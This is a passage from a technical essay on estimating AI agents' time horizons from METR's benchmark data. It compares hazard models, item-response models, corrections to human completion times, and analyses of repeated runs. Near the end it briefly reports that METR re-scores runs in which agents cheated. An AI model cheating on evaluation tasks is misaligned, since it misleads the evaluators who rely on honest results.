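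Ord found that people did not fit the model. They succeeded at about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours, which would imply a 6% success rate at 12 hours. Their actual rate at 12 hours was above 20%. He suggested that people might be better at correcting errors. He also gave a more mundane explanation, which is that the data mix people of different ability.

### The Weibull fits

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data. The estimated shape parameter, k, was below 1 for every model, which implies a falling hazard. Zhao reports that Hamilton's estimates of k were 0.6 to 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people.

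This changed Ord's mind, and in February 2026 he wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably do not have a half-life. He was convinced because k was significantly below 1 for every model, and he put the typical value for agents at 0.6. The better fit alone would not have persuaded him, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

The table compares what the curves predict when the 50% horizon is one hour.

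| | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.6 (agents) | Weibull, k = 0.37 (people) | Log-logistic, slope 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success at 1 minute | 99% | 94% | 86% | 98% |
| Success at 15 minutes | 84% | 74% | 66% | 80% |
| Success at 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Success at 2 hours | 25% | 35% | 41% | 33% |
| Success at 8 hours | 0.4% | 9% | 22% | 11% |
| 80% horizon | 19 minutes | 9 minutes | 3 minutes | 15 minutes |
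| 99% horizon | 52 seconds | 3 seconds | 0.04 seconds | 36 seconds |

A falling hazard makes an agent worse at short tasks and better at long ones than the half-life model predicts. Ord points out that a low k is therefore neither good nor bad in itself. People with k = 0.37 would beat an agent with the same 50% horizon at eight-hour tasks and lose to it at one-minute tasks.

The success rates in the table for the Weibull curve for agents and the log-logistic curve never differ by more than about six percentage points, but the curves' 99% horizons differ by a factor of 12. In the fits to METR's data that Ord discusses, the factor was 20. The log-logistic curve fitted that data slightly better, but Ord slightly preferred the Weibull curve because he found it more plausible in advance. He concluded that nobody knows the 99% horizons. METR estimates that measuring one would take about 300 highly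 diverse tasks in each band of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or wrongly scored.

The choice of hazard model affects forecasts. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025. Ord calculated that, at that pace and with a constant hazard, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does. With k = 0.6, the lag would be about six years.

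### Length as a measure of difficulty

Hilton offered an explanation of the log-logistic curve that doesn't involve a hazard. A longer task has more parts, so its hardest part is likely to be harder. In Hilton's simplified model, success depends only on how the agent's ability compares with the difficulty of that hardest part.

Imagine that the agent draws 60 random numbers and the task draws 120, all from the same distribution. The agent succeeds if the largest of the 180 numbers is one of its own. Each number is equally likely to be the largest, so the probability of success is 60/180, or one third. In general, an agent with a numbers beats a task with n numbers with probability a/(a + n). If n is proportional to the task's human time, this is exactly the log-logistic curve with a slope of 1. (Chess ratings rest on a similar formula, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the odds of winning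 equal the ratio of the players' strengths.)

The model therefore predicts the slope β instead of treating it as a free parameter. Hilton ran METR's code and got slopes from 0.71 to 1.13 for 14 AI models, with 12 of the 14 below 1. The slope for people was 0.56. Hilton attributes the slightly low values to errors in the human times, which flatten the curve. METR's penalty on steep slopes probably contributed too.

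The slopes are close enough to 1 to make the alternative model a serious rival to the half-life model, but both are greatly simplified. As Hilton notes, the half-life model ignores an agent's ability to recover from small errors, and the alternative ignores failures on anything but the hardest part. Ord replied that a more natural model would have the agent face the parts one after another, each with its own difficulty. He regarded the constant hazard rate as a null hypothesis and expected something better to replace it.

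### How constant hazards can look like a falling one

The Weibull fits describe a collection of tasks, so the fitted hazard can fall even if the hazard doesn't fall within any single task. The demographers Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, give the example of released prisoners, whose rate of reoffending falls with time since release. This could happen even if nobody's risk changes, because those most likely to reoffend tend to do so early, and the people who remain have a lower risk.

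Their numbers work equally well for tasks. Suppose that at every length, 80% of tasks are treacherous, with a hazard of 0.06 per human-minute, and 20% are straightforward, with a hazard of 0.01. Both hazards are constant. The evaluator can't tell the two kinds apart and sees only the overall success rate,

p(t) = 0.8e^(−0.06t) + 0.2e^(−0.01t).

| Task length | Overall success rate | Treacherous tasks as a share of successes | Apparent hazard per minute |
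|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 80% | 0.050 |
| 10 minutes | 62% | 71% | 0.045 |
| 30 minutes | 28% | 47% | 0.034 |
| 1 hour | 13% | 17% | 0.018 |
| 2 hours | 6% | 1% | 0.010 |

The apparent hazard is the average of 0.06 and 0.01, weighted by the share of successes from each kind of task. Most successes at ten minutes are on treacherous tasks, but almost all at two hours are on straightforward ones. The apparent hazard therefore falls by nearly four fifths between those lengths, even though the agent's hazard never fell during any task. A Weibull curve drawn through the success rates at ten minutes and two hours has a shape parameter of 0.71, well inside the range that Hamilton reported for real agents.

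Zhao proved in a November 2026 paper that every log-logistic curve with a slope β of at most 1, and every Weibull curve with a shape k of at most 1, is a mixture of constant hazards. This explanation is therefore always available for the curves METR and Hamilton fitted when β or k is in that range. When β is exactly 1, the hazards in the mixture follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/h. If β is above 1, the log-logistic hazard rises at first, which no mixture of constant hazards can do.

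Hilton's model is a mixture of this kind. Suppose the numbers are uniform between 0 and 1 and the agent's largest is 0.99. The agent succeeds if all n of the task's numbers are below 0.99, which has probability 0.99ⁿ. Each extra part of the task multiplies the chance of success by 0.99, as it would with a constant hazard. The hazard varies between attempts because the agent draws new numbers for each one. The same procedure can therefore be described as either a single comparison with the hardest part or a constant risk at every part.

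A small number of failures unrelated to task length would have a similar effect. METR notes that agents occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy. Suppose an agent has a true half-life of one hour but also fails 2% of tasks for reasons unrelated to length. A Weibull curve through its success rates at one minute and one hour would have a shape parameter of 0.76.

Ord had described the problem in a 2025 footnote, which says that some tasks are plausibly easier per minute than others, and that averaging over them would make the hazard appear to decline even if it were constant within every task. The later finding that k is below 1 for every model doesn't remove this possibility, since all the models attempted much the same tasks. If k mostly reflects the collection of tasks, it is easier to explain why it stayed near 0.6 while agents improved so much. Zhao also simulated tasks that each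 had a constant hazard but differed widely in difficulty, and the Weibull fit gave a shape of 0.532.

### Rising hazards under the same curve

The hazard could even be rising within each task. Zhao's second result assumes that every task has a Weibull hazard with the same shape k, multiplied by a frailty that varies from task to task but has the same distribution at every length. Under these assumptions, a log-logistic curve with slope β can arise exactly when k ≥ β.

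The lower limit on k comes from short tasks. Halving a task's length divides its probability of failure by at most 2^k, so the average over many tasks can't fall faster than that either. On the log-logistic curve, the probability of failing a short task is about (t/h)^β, so halving the length divides it by 2^β. Therefore k must be at least β. For example, a slope of β = 0.8 requires failures to become 1.74 times rarer with each halving, but with k = 0.5 they could become at most 1.41 times rarer.

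The slope sets no upper limit on k within tasks, because a wider spread of frailty can always compensate for a steeper rise in hazard. With a slope of 0.8, the hazard within each task could be falling (k = 0.8), constant (k = 1) or proportional to the work done so far (k = 2), and the curve would be the same. As k grows without limit, each task becomes one that the agent either always or never completes, which is the ceiling reading of T. The same argument applies to Weibull fits, so Hamilton's estimates show only that k within tasks is at least as large as the fitted shape parameter.

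Zhao applies the result by comparing an agent's 80% horizon with its 50% horizon. If the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, the slope is at most 1, and the curve is compatible with a constant hazard. A larger ratio would mean, within this model, that the hazard rises. In METR's first set of results, the estimated slope was 1.07 for OpenAI's o3 and 1.11 for its GPT-5, both just above 1. In the second set, which has more tasks, the estimates were 0.90 and 0.79. Because the estimates changed this much between sets, the slope is weak evidence of a rising hazard.

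Someone deciding whether to replace an agent halfway through a job would need to know which explanation is right. Suppose the hazard really does fall during each task for the agent with k = 0.6 and a 50% horizon of one hour. Having survived the first hour of a two-hour job, that agent has a 70% chance of surviving the second. A fresh agent taking over at that point would start at the high early hazard and have only a 50% chance, so the handover would cut the overall success rate from 35% to 25%. If the hazard is constant within each task, the handover makes no difference, and if the hazard rises, a fresh agent would do better. All three possibilities can produce the same success rates at every task length. Zhao uses repeated runs of the same task to narrow them down.

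### Success rates within the tested range

The success rates are still valid. In the two-group example, the agent completes 13% of one-hour tasks, so an evaluator who draws another one-hour task from the same collection can expect a 13% chance of success without knowing why the others failed. The 50% time horizon summarizes such rates, so it is valid whether the hazard falls, stays constant or rises.

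METR tested how well different curves predict an agent's results on unseen tasks by fitting each curve to all but one family of tasks and comparing its predictions with the agent's results on that family. The Weibull curve, the usual log-logistic curve and a locally fitted curve with no fixed formula did about equally well. A log-logistic curve with one slope shared by all agents did slightly better. For Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model in METR's data at the time, the reasonable methods gave 50% horizons that differed by at most a factor of about 1.5 and 80% horizons that differed by at most a factor of two.

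A fitted curve can still mislead within the tested range, because results at one end affect the estimate at the other. When METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only added successes. The horizon fell because the curve became steeper once it no longer had to fit failures on easy tasks. Success also doesn't decline evenly as tasks get longer. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* finds that tasks get hardly any harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. An evaluator who wants the success rate at two hours should therefore compare the fitted value with the raw success rate on tasks of roughly that length.

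The rates also apply only to similar tasks. In METR's follow-up work, horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and research tasks. METR considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Beyond that point, the estimate depends mainly on the assumed curve, much as the estimated mean life of the 90 devices does.

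## AI task data: unequal difficulty, test ceilings and uncertain human times

METR's curve describes each task by a single number, the time it takes a human. That number is not enough, because some one-hour tasks are harder for an agent than others, some agents failed none of the longest tasks, and METR doesn't know exactly how long each task takes a person.

### A hidden difficulty for each task

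An agent that fails a one-hour task may be weak, or the task may be unusually hard, but if nearly every agent fails it, the task is probably harder than its length suggests. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian use this idea to estimate the difficulty of METR's 228 tasks from the results of 26 AI systems. Their technique comes from item-response theory, which is used to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions from the same set of answers.

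Their main proposal, Model 2, gives each AI an ability a and each task a difficulty d. The chance of success on a single run is

log-odds of success = a − βd,

where β is the same for every AI. Nobody observes d directly, but it is related to the task's human time t:

d = f(log₂ t) + family effect + the task's own deviation.

Here f is a smooth curve that can't fall as t increases. METR's usual model assumes in effect that f is a straight line. The family effect is how much harder or easier all the tasks in one family are than their lengths suggest, and the deviation is what remains for the individual task. Both come from normal distributions with a mean of zero, and their spreads can change with task length. Because the model includes the family effect, it doesn't need METR's rule of giving less weight to tasks from large families. It also accounts for repeated runs of one AI at one task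 agreeing more often than independent runs would, so eight passes in eight runs count as fewer than eight separate pieces of evidence.

Nguyen and Fithian use EM because the difficulties are hidden. If the difficulties were known, estimating the abilities and the curve f would be an ordinary regression problem. The E-step computes the probability of each possible difficulty for each task, given the task's length, its family and the results of every AI that attempted it. The M-step uses those probabilities to re-estimate the abilities, β, f and the spreads.

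The E-step averages over all possible difficulties, and that average has no formula. Nguyen and Fithian approximate it by Gauss–Hermite quadrature, which replaces the average with a weighted sum over a few chosen values. For a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the three-value version uses −1.73, 0 and 1.73, with weights of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6.

Suppose β is 1, and three AIs with abilities 0, 1 and 2 each attempt a task once and fail. If the task had a difficulty of 0, their chances of success would have been 50%, 73% and 88%.

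| Possible difficulty | Weight before the results | Chance that all three fail | Weight after the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.73 | 17% | 0.02% | 0.1% |
| 0 | 67% | 1.6% | 20% |
| 1.73 | 17% | 25% | 79% |

The expected difficulty rises from 0 to 1.37. The exact figure is 1.32, and a sum over more values would come closer to that. Each AI in the example made only one attempt, so an analyst can estimate hidden difficulty from one-shot results if several AIs attempt the same tasks.

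Model 2 predicts an AI's chance of success on a new task of length t by averaging that chance over all the difficulties a task of that length might have. The 50% horizon is the length at which this average equals one half.

### The flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

Nguyen and Fithian tested Model 2 on tasks that were not used to fit it. They divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results on each group after fitting the model to the other four. Their baseline was the log-logistic curve with one slope shared by all AIs, which had made the best predictions in METR's comparison. Model 2 beat the baseline on all 12 combinations of four accuracy measures and three ways of weighting the tasks.

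Nguyen and Fithian's Model 1, which has the same kind of curve f but no hidden difficulties, also improved predictions. Much of the gain may therefore come from making f flexible. METR had suggested such a curve in January 2026, but fitting a separate one to each agent did not improve METR's predictions. Nguyen and Fithian fitted one curve to all 26 AIs, which gave them more data for it.

The fitted f is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. An AI whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows the same tenfold rise for both. In the flat stretch, small changes in performance can change the horizon a lot. Suppose an agent succeeds at 52% of 2-minute tasks and 48% of 30-minute tasks. Its 50% horizon becomes 30 minutes if its success rate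 rises by two percentage points at every length, and 2 minutes if the rate falls by two points.

Most of the improvement over the baseline came from AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, from around the time of GPT-4. Some of the revised horizons for these AIs lie outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest AIs, the two models and the baseline give nearly the same curves, so the flat stretch is no reason to doubt METR's estimates for them.

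Nguyen and Fithian also found that the abilities from Model 2, after rescaling, match METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than Model 2's own horizons do. METR's chart therefore seems to be a good record of ability, even where it converts ability into minutes incorrectly.

### Hidden difficulty and the 80% horizon

When tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, an agent's 80% horizon is longer for a task of ordinary difficulty than for a task drawn at random. Suppose an agent's success rate on tasks of ordinary difficulty follows a log-logistic curve with a slope of 1 and a 50% horizon of one hour. Its 80% horizon on those tasks is 15 minutes. If half of all tasks behave as if they were four times as long as they are, and the other half as if they were a quarter as long, its 80% horizon for a task drawn at random is about 9 minutes.

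For a random task, the 50% horizon is still one hour, because the agent passes 20% of the hard one-hour tasks and 80% of the easy ones. But the 80% horizon drops from 15 minutes to 8.6, where the agent passes 97% of the easy tasks and 63% of the hard ones. Its success rate on easy tasks can't go above 100%, so it can't make up for the lower rate on hard ones. If the factor is 16 instead of four, the 80% horizon for a random task is 2.5 minutes.

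Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted a Bayesian item-response model to METR's data and concluded that the 80% horizons are off by about an order of magnitude. In the example above, a tenfold gap between ordinary and random tasks would require a factor of about 27.

An error that large seems unlikely if the 80% horizon refers to randomly chosen tasks. METR fits its curve to the success rates on all tasks, including hard ones, so the curve already reflects the spread of difficulty. The curve could still have the wrong shape, but for Claude Opus 4.6, the log-logistic curve and a locally fitted curve with no fixed formula both give an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. But an evaluator who wants to know how an agent will do on a task of ordinary difficulty needs a model of hidden difficulty, which may give a very different answer.

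Moss also fitted four trends to the growth of horizons over time. The trends predicted held-out data about equally well and gave similar estimates for the past, but their forecasts differed greatly.

### When an agent passes nearly every task

To measure a horizon, METR needs tasks that the agent usually passes and tasks that it usually fails. If an agent passes every task, its horizon is right-censored, meaning the results give only a lower bound.

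The estimate becomes unstable well before that point. Suppose an agent attempts ten 16-hour tasks once each, and the analyst takes the slope of the log-logistic curve from shorter tasks. The table gives the 50% horizon in hours.

| Tasks passed | Slope 0.8 | Slope 1 | Slope 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 7 of 10 | 46 | 37 | 32 |
| 8 of 10 | 91 | 64 | 51 |
| 9 of 10 | 249 | 144 | 100 |
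| 10 of 10 | No limit | No limit | No limit |

With a slope of 1, passing one more task raises the estimate from 64 hours to 144. When the agent passes ten, the likelihood keeps rising as the horizon increases, so it has no maximum. The slope doesn't affect the estimate when the agent passes half the tasks, but changes it by a factor of 2.5 when the agent passes nine.

In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its suite, raising the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, with none longer than 30 hours. The next month it measured Anthropic's newly released Claude Opus 4.6. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a 50% horizon of 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The upper end is 5.5 times the estimate, while the estimate is only 2.4 times the lower end, because Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which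 left few failures to limit the horizon from above.

METR calculates such intervals with a bootstrap. It draws task families at random, then tasks within them and attempts at each task, and refits the curve to each new sample. A sample with few of the agent's failures on long tasks gives a very long horizon. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was twice that for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. Lee points out that this could be due to faster progress or to noise.

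A few tasks can substantially change a model's estimated time horizon. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, including all five from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. When METR left out the public tasks, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because of RE-Bench. The model succeeded every time on one of the RE-Bench problems, which its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5, had always failed. Leaked answers could produce such a jump, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized the RE-Bench problems. METR noted that the model is particularly good at optimization, which those problems require.

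METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the expanded suite as nearly saturated. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos and a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* put the model's time horizon at roughly 16 hours.

On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presents its evaluations of public models on longer tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tasks would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and some are more open-ended. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but the models are weaker at tasks that require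 judgment than at coding. In one task, the models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, they scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Longer tasks raise the ceiling, so METR can find failures by agents that passed nearly everything before. But a horizon measured on the new tasks may not mean the same thing as one measured on the old tasks. Nguyen and Fithian point out that there is no reason to expect f to stay nearly linear beyond the current range. If it has another flat stretch at, say, 50 to 500 hours, horizons could rise sharply with little change in ability. For open-ended tasks, someone also has to decide what counts as a success. It is also harder to find out how long people need for longer tasks.

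### People who fail or give up

METR typically has about four people attempt each task, but it counts only the successful attempts towards the task's human time. If someone gives up after six hours, their completion time is right-censored at six hours, and leaving it out makes the task look shorter than it is.

Suppose five people would need 2, 3, 4, 8 and 16 hours for a task, but everyone has to stop after 6 hours. The geometric mean of all five times is 5.0 hours, but the geometric mean for the three people who finish is only 2.9 hours.

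EM can use the two unfinished attempts. If the logarithms of the times follow a normal distribution, the E-step computes the expected values of each unfinished attempt's log time and its square, given that the time exceeds 6 hours. The M-step then re-estimates the mean and standard deviation of the distribution. In this example, the procedure converges to a geometric mean of about 4.6 hours.

The correction assumes that people stop for reasons unrelated to how much longer they would have needed, such as a fixed time limit. Someone who gives up because they are stuck probably has more work left than the model predicts. Someone who could never have finished has no completion time, like an immune unit in a cure model.

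If tasks take humans longer than METR's records suggest, the agents that pass them have longer time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 29 November 2026) reanalysed the trend to account for failed human attempts. This raised the horizons by 28 to 47% but changed their doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

Doubling times are more robust because they depend only on the ratios between horizons. If every task takes 40% longer than recorded, every horizon is also 40% longer, and the growth from one model to the next is unchanged. A correction that is larger for long tasks would change the growth, but the range ErnestScribbler found is too narrow to change it much. Even if the oldest model's horizon rose by 28% and the newest model's by 47%, the trend would gain only a fifth of a doubling, compared with the roughly seven and a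 half doublings between GPT-4, which has a horizon of 4 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6.

### Noise in the human times

Even when everyone succeeds, a few people's times give only a rough estimate of how long a task takes. In a research note METR published in March 2026, Alexander Barry measured this noise by comparing different people's times on the same task. About 80% of individual times were within a factor of three of the task's true length, which Barry estimated from the geometric mean. Averaging four successful attempts would reduce that factor to about 1.6.

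METR had no valid human time for 29% of the tasks, for instance because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead. Barry checked such estimates on tasks that people had also completed and found that 80% were within a factor of four of the true length. By this measure, an expert's estimate provides about half as much information about a task's length as one timed attempt.

Errors in the recorded human times don't cancel out. The suite contains few very long tasks, so a task recorded near the top of the range is more likely to be a shorter task whose time was overestimated than a longer one whose time was underestimated. Agents that pass such tasks get horizons that are too long. Noise has the opposite effect on 80% horizons. If METR records a long task as a short one, agents will seem to fail at short tasks, which flattens the curve and lowers the 80% horizon.

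As a simple check, Barry capped every task's length at 8 hours, and the 50% horizons of recent models fell by 10 to 15%. Some were still above 8 hours, so a few tasks with greatly overestimated lengths can't be the main reason for the long horizons.

Barry also tried SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". This method adds more noise to the data, measures how the result changes, and extends that trend backwards to estimate the result without noise. Barry created 200 data sets at each level of added noise and refitted the curve to each. For Claude Opus 4.6, the fitted trend implies that doubling the noise variance multiplies the 50% horizon by about 1.57. Dividing the original estimate of about 12 hours by 1.57 gives a noise-free horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes.

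| Curve fitted to Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon corrected for noise | Change | 80% horizon corrected for noise | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-logistic, own slope | 7 h 38 min | −36% | 1 h 16 min | +9% |
| Log-logistic, shared slope | 7 h 51 min | −6% | 1 h 30 min | −6% |
| Weibull | 6 h 49 min | −39% | 1 h 14 min | +9% |

The curves agree more closely after the correction. With a shared slope, the horizon was already shorter and the correction barely changes it, which further supports using a shared slope. But the correction is very uncertain. Across the simulated data sets, adding the same amount of noise again lengthened the horizon by anywhere from 0 to 150%. Barry could not rule out a true reduction of anywhere from 0 to 60%. For models before Claude Opus 4.5, noise made little difference to the 50% horizon.

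Correcting for noise shortens the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, and counting failed attempts lengthens it. If both corrections applied in full, they would largely cancel, since raising the noise-corrected 7 hours 38 minutes by 28 to 47% gives about 10 to 11 hours. This calculation is rough because the two analyses handle the human times differently and were not designed to be combined.

When ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in the human times, the confidence intervals for the horizons widened by only 14%. Random errors partly average out over 228 tasks, but a systematic error would shift all the horizons. They would be off by a factor of 2.3 if METR's participants as a group were faster or slower than typical professionals by as much as individuals differ from one another. METR thinks its human times probably overstate how long everyday work takes, because the participants know much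 less about each task than someone who does such work regularly. If so, an 8-hour horizon would correspond to less than 8 hours of work for an experienced employee.

An error of this kind would not change the doubling time if it were the same for all tasks, but it would vary if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people. Suppose recorded horizons grow from 1 hour to 8 hours in a year, which is three doublings of four months each. If the people who did the 8-hour tasks were twice as fast as those who did the 1-hour tasks, the slower group would have needed 16 hours for the longer tasks, and the true growth would be four doublings of three months each. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and has asked METR for the necessary data.

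## Repeated runs and step records of AI agents

Suppose an agent succeeds at half of all one-hour tasks. It might have a 50% chance of solving each task, or it might always solve half of the tasks and never solve the others. An evaluator who runs each task once can't tell which is true, because about half of the runs succeed either way. Running each task a second time separates the two cases, because both runs would succeed on about 25% of tasks in the first case and 50% in the second. The difference also matters to users, because retrying a failed task helps only in the first case.

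### How often runs agree

Real agents fall between these extremes. METR reports that GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, failed every run on another third and had mixed results on the rest. This range includes the model's time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. If every run had been a coin toss, six runs would have had the same result on only about 3% of tasks.

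In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian report that, across all of METR's agents and tasks, an agent's repeated runs at a task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. They would have expected about 60% if runs were independent and the fitted curve, which predicts success from how long a task takes humans, gave the true success rate for every task. Even 60% is high, because many tasks are far too easy or far too hard for a given agent. The gap between the two figures means that the time a task takes humans leaves out much of what decides whether an agent succeeds.

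More recently, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (*cua-speedrun*, 2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra five times on each of 50 desktop computer tasks. The average success rate was 87.2%. The table compares the results with what independent runs would produce if every task had that success rate.

| Successes in five runs | Tasks observed | Tasks expected if all were equally difficult |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42 | 25.2 |
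| 4 | 2 | 18.5 |
| 1 to 3 | 0 | 6.3 |
| 0 | 6 | 0.002 |

Five attempts at each task raised the share that the agent solved at least once only from 87.2% to 88%. An evaluator with a fixed number of runs would have learned more about this agent by testing it on new tasks than by repeating the same ones.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) calls this kind of agreement outcome consistency and treats it as a part of reliability that a success rate doesn't measure. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) makes the same point and cites results from τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents use tools while dealing with a user. GPT-4o succeeded there in 61% of single attempts, and in all eight of its attempts on 25% of tasks. If every task had a 61% success rate and runs were independent, the second figure would have been 2%, so most of the agent's perfect scores came from tasks that it could solve dependably.

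### Two successes as one longer run

Agreement between runs can also provide evidence about the hazard. A single success curve can't show whether the hazard rises or falls within a task, because differences between tasks can produce the same curve. Zhao separates the two explanations by using repeated runs of the same task, which share its difficulty.

In the frailty model introduced earlier, where every task has the same Weibull shape k, an agent's chance of success at a task with length t and frailty Z is

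p = exp[−Z(t/s)^k].

If two runs are independent once the task is fixed, the chance that both succeed is

p² = exp[−2Z(t/s)^k] = exp[−Z(2^(1/k) × t/s)^k].

The last expression is the chance that one run succeeds at a task with the same frailty that is 2^(1/k) times as long. This is true for every value of Z, and Z has the same distribution at every length, so it is also true of the average over all tasks:

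probability of two successes at length t = S(2^(1/k) × t).

The curve for two successes is the single-run curve shifted left by 1/k units on a log₂ axis, where each unit is a doubling of task length.

With a constant hazard, k is 1 and the curve moves by exactly one doubling, because two runs of a one-hour task carry the same risk as one run of a two-hour task. If the hazard rises during a task, the second hour of a two-hour task is riskier than the first, but a second run of a one-hour task starts again at the low early hazard. Two one-hour runs are then safer than one two-hour run, so the curve moves by less than one doubling.

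The table shows the effect for an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour and a log-logistic slope of 0.8. The single-run curve is the same in every row.

| Shape within each task, k | Shift in doublings, 1/k | Both runs succeed at one hour | Length at which both succeed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (falling hazard) | 1.25 | 33% | 25 minutes |
| 1 (constant hazard) | 1 | 36% | 30 minutes |
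| 2 (rising hazard) | 0.5 | 43% | 42 minutes |
| No limit (always or never solved) | 0 | 50% | 60 minutes |

The same argument works for more runs. The chance of four successes in four runs at a given task length equals the chance of success in a single run at 4^(1/k) times that length. With a constant hazard, an agent's horizon for four successes would therefore be a quarter of its ordinary horizon. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's runs by Merlet Echavarría, who found that the ordinary horizon was only about 2.3 or 2.4 times as long as the four-success horizon on average. Within the frailty model, that corresponds to a 1/k of 0.61 to 0.63, which suggests a rising hazard.

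Inferring the hazard's direction doesn't require the Weibull formula. Let H(t) be the total hazard that a task of length t accumulates when Z is 1. A second run doubles this total. If the average hazard, H(t)/t, never rises with length, a task twice as long accumulates at most twice the total. A single run would then need a task at least twice as long to match the risk of two runs, so the shift is at least one doubling at every length. A smaller shift is evidence that the average hazard rises over some range of lengths, but not necessarily all.

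### The reanalysis of METR's runs

Zhao applied this to both of METR's public data sets, which have 170 and 228 tasks. For a task with y successes in n runs, the share of pairs in which both runs succeeded is y(y − 1)/[n(n − 1)]. An agent with four successes in six runs gets 12/30, or 40%. Squaring its success rate would give 44%, but that method overestimates on average because chance variation in the number of successes inflates the square. Zhao fitted METR's usual log-logistic curve to the success rates, then found how far the curve had to move to match the pairs. He repeated the calculation on 1,000 random resamples of the task families to get 95% intervals for 1/k.

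An interval entirely above one would point to a falling hazard. Zhao varied the choice of tasks and their weights in hundreds of combinations of model and method, and no interval in the main analyses was entirely above one. The data therefore don't support the claim that agents become safer as they work through a task. Zhao describes this as a failure to find a falling hazard, which is weaker than evidence against one.

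An interval entirely below one points to a rising hazard. The next table counts such intervals among the leading models, which Zhao defines as those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes. METR launches many runs at the same time, so one row uses only pairs of runs from different batches. A new batch begins when at least an hour passes between one start time and the next.

| Runs and tasks in the analysis | 170-task set | 228-task set |
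|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 models | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| All pairs, only tasks that people had completed under timing | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

For GPT-5, the estimate of 1/k from different batches was 0.30 (interval 0.12 to 0.54) in the 170-task set and 0.45 (interval 0.23 to 0.82) in the 228-task set. The two models that missed the threshold in the 228-task set, Claude 4 Opus and Claude Opus 4.6, also had estimates well below one (0.67 and 0.57), but their intervals extended to 1.19 and 1.05. The other five leading models had too few pairs from different batches for an estimate. The two data sets share 155 tasks and some runs, so their results do not independently confirm each other.

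The bottom row is the most troubling because the evidence for a rising hazard in the larger set disappears when Zhao leaves out the many tasks for which METR relies on an expert's estimate of the human time. This may be partly because fewer tasks give wider intervals, but the estimates also moved. The median 1/k rose from 0.66 to 0.78 across all 20 models that Zhao could analyse in the 228-task set. With only the estimated-time tasks, he could analyse 13 models, and their median was 0.98. Zhao suggests that errors in the human times or a changing mix of tasks might be responsible, but could not establish either.

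### Why the shift might mislead

The calculation requires runs to be independent once the task is fixed. If a shared server breaks, all the runs using it may fail together for a reason unrelated to the task, which makes 1/k too small and creates false evidence of a rising hazard. In an example Zhao calculated, a correlation of 0.1 between runs lowers the estimate from a true value of 0.5 to 0.37. This is why the comparison between batches is valuable.

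Zhao also checked whether runs in the same batch agreed more often than runs in different batches. He found no clear excess, but in simulations this check detected a true extra correlation of 0.1 at most 13% of the time. The correlation would have to be much larger, between 0.57 and 0.77, to account for the results of the leading models in the 170-task set. In the 228-task set, a correlation of 0.26 would be enough to account for the least robust result.

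Comparing batches can't remove a correlation that lasts from one batch to the next. It also doesn't help if the decision to rerun a task depends on how the agent did. METR says that it often restarts runs because its infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing, and that reviewers re-score runs in which the agent cheated. In an extreme example from Zhao, the hazard is constant and a task's chance of entering the analysis equals the agent's chance of solving it. The estimate of 1/k is then 1.73 instead of 1. If the chance of entering equals the agent's chance of failing, the estimate is 1.14. Both kinds of selection would hide a rising hazard, but other kinds could have the opposite effect.

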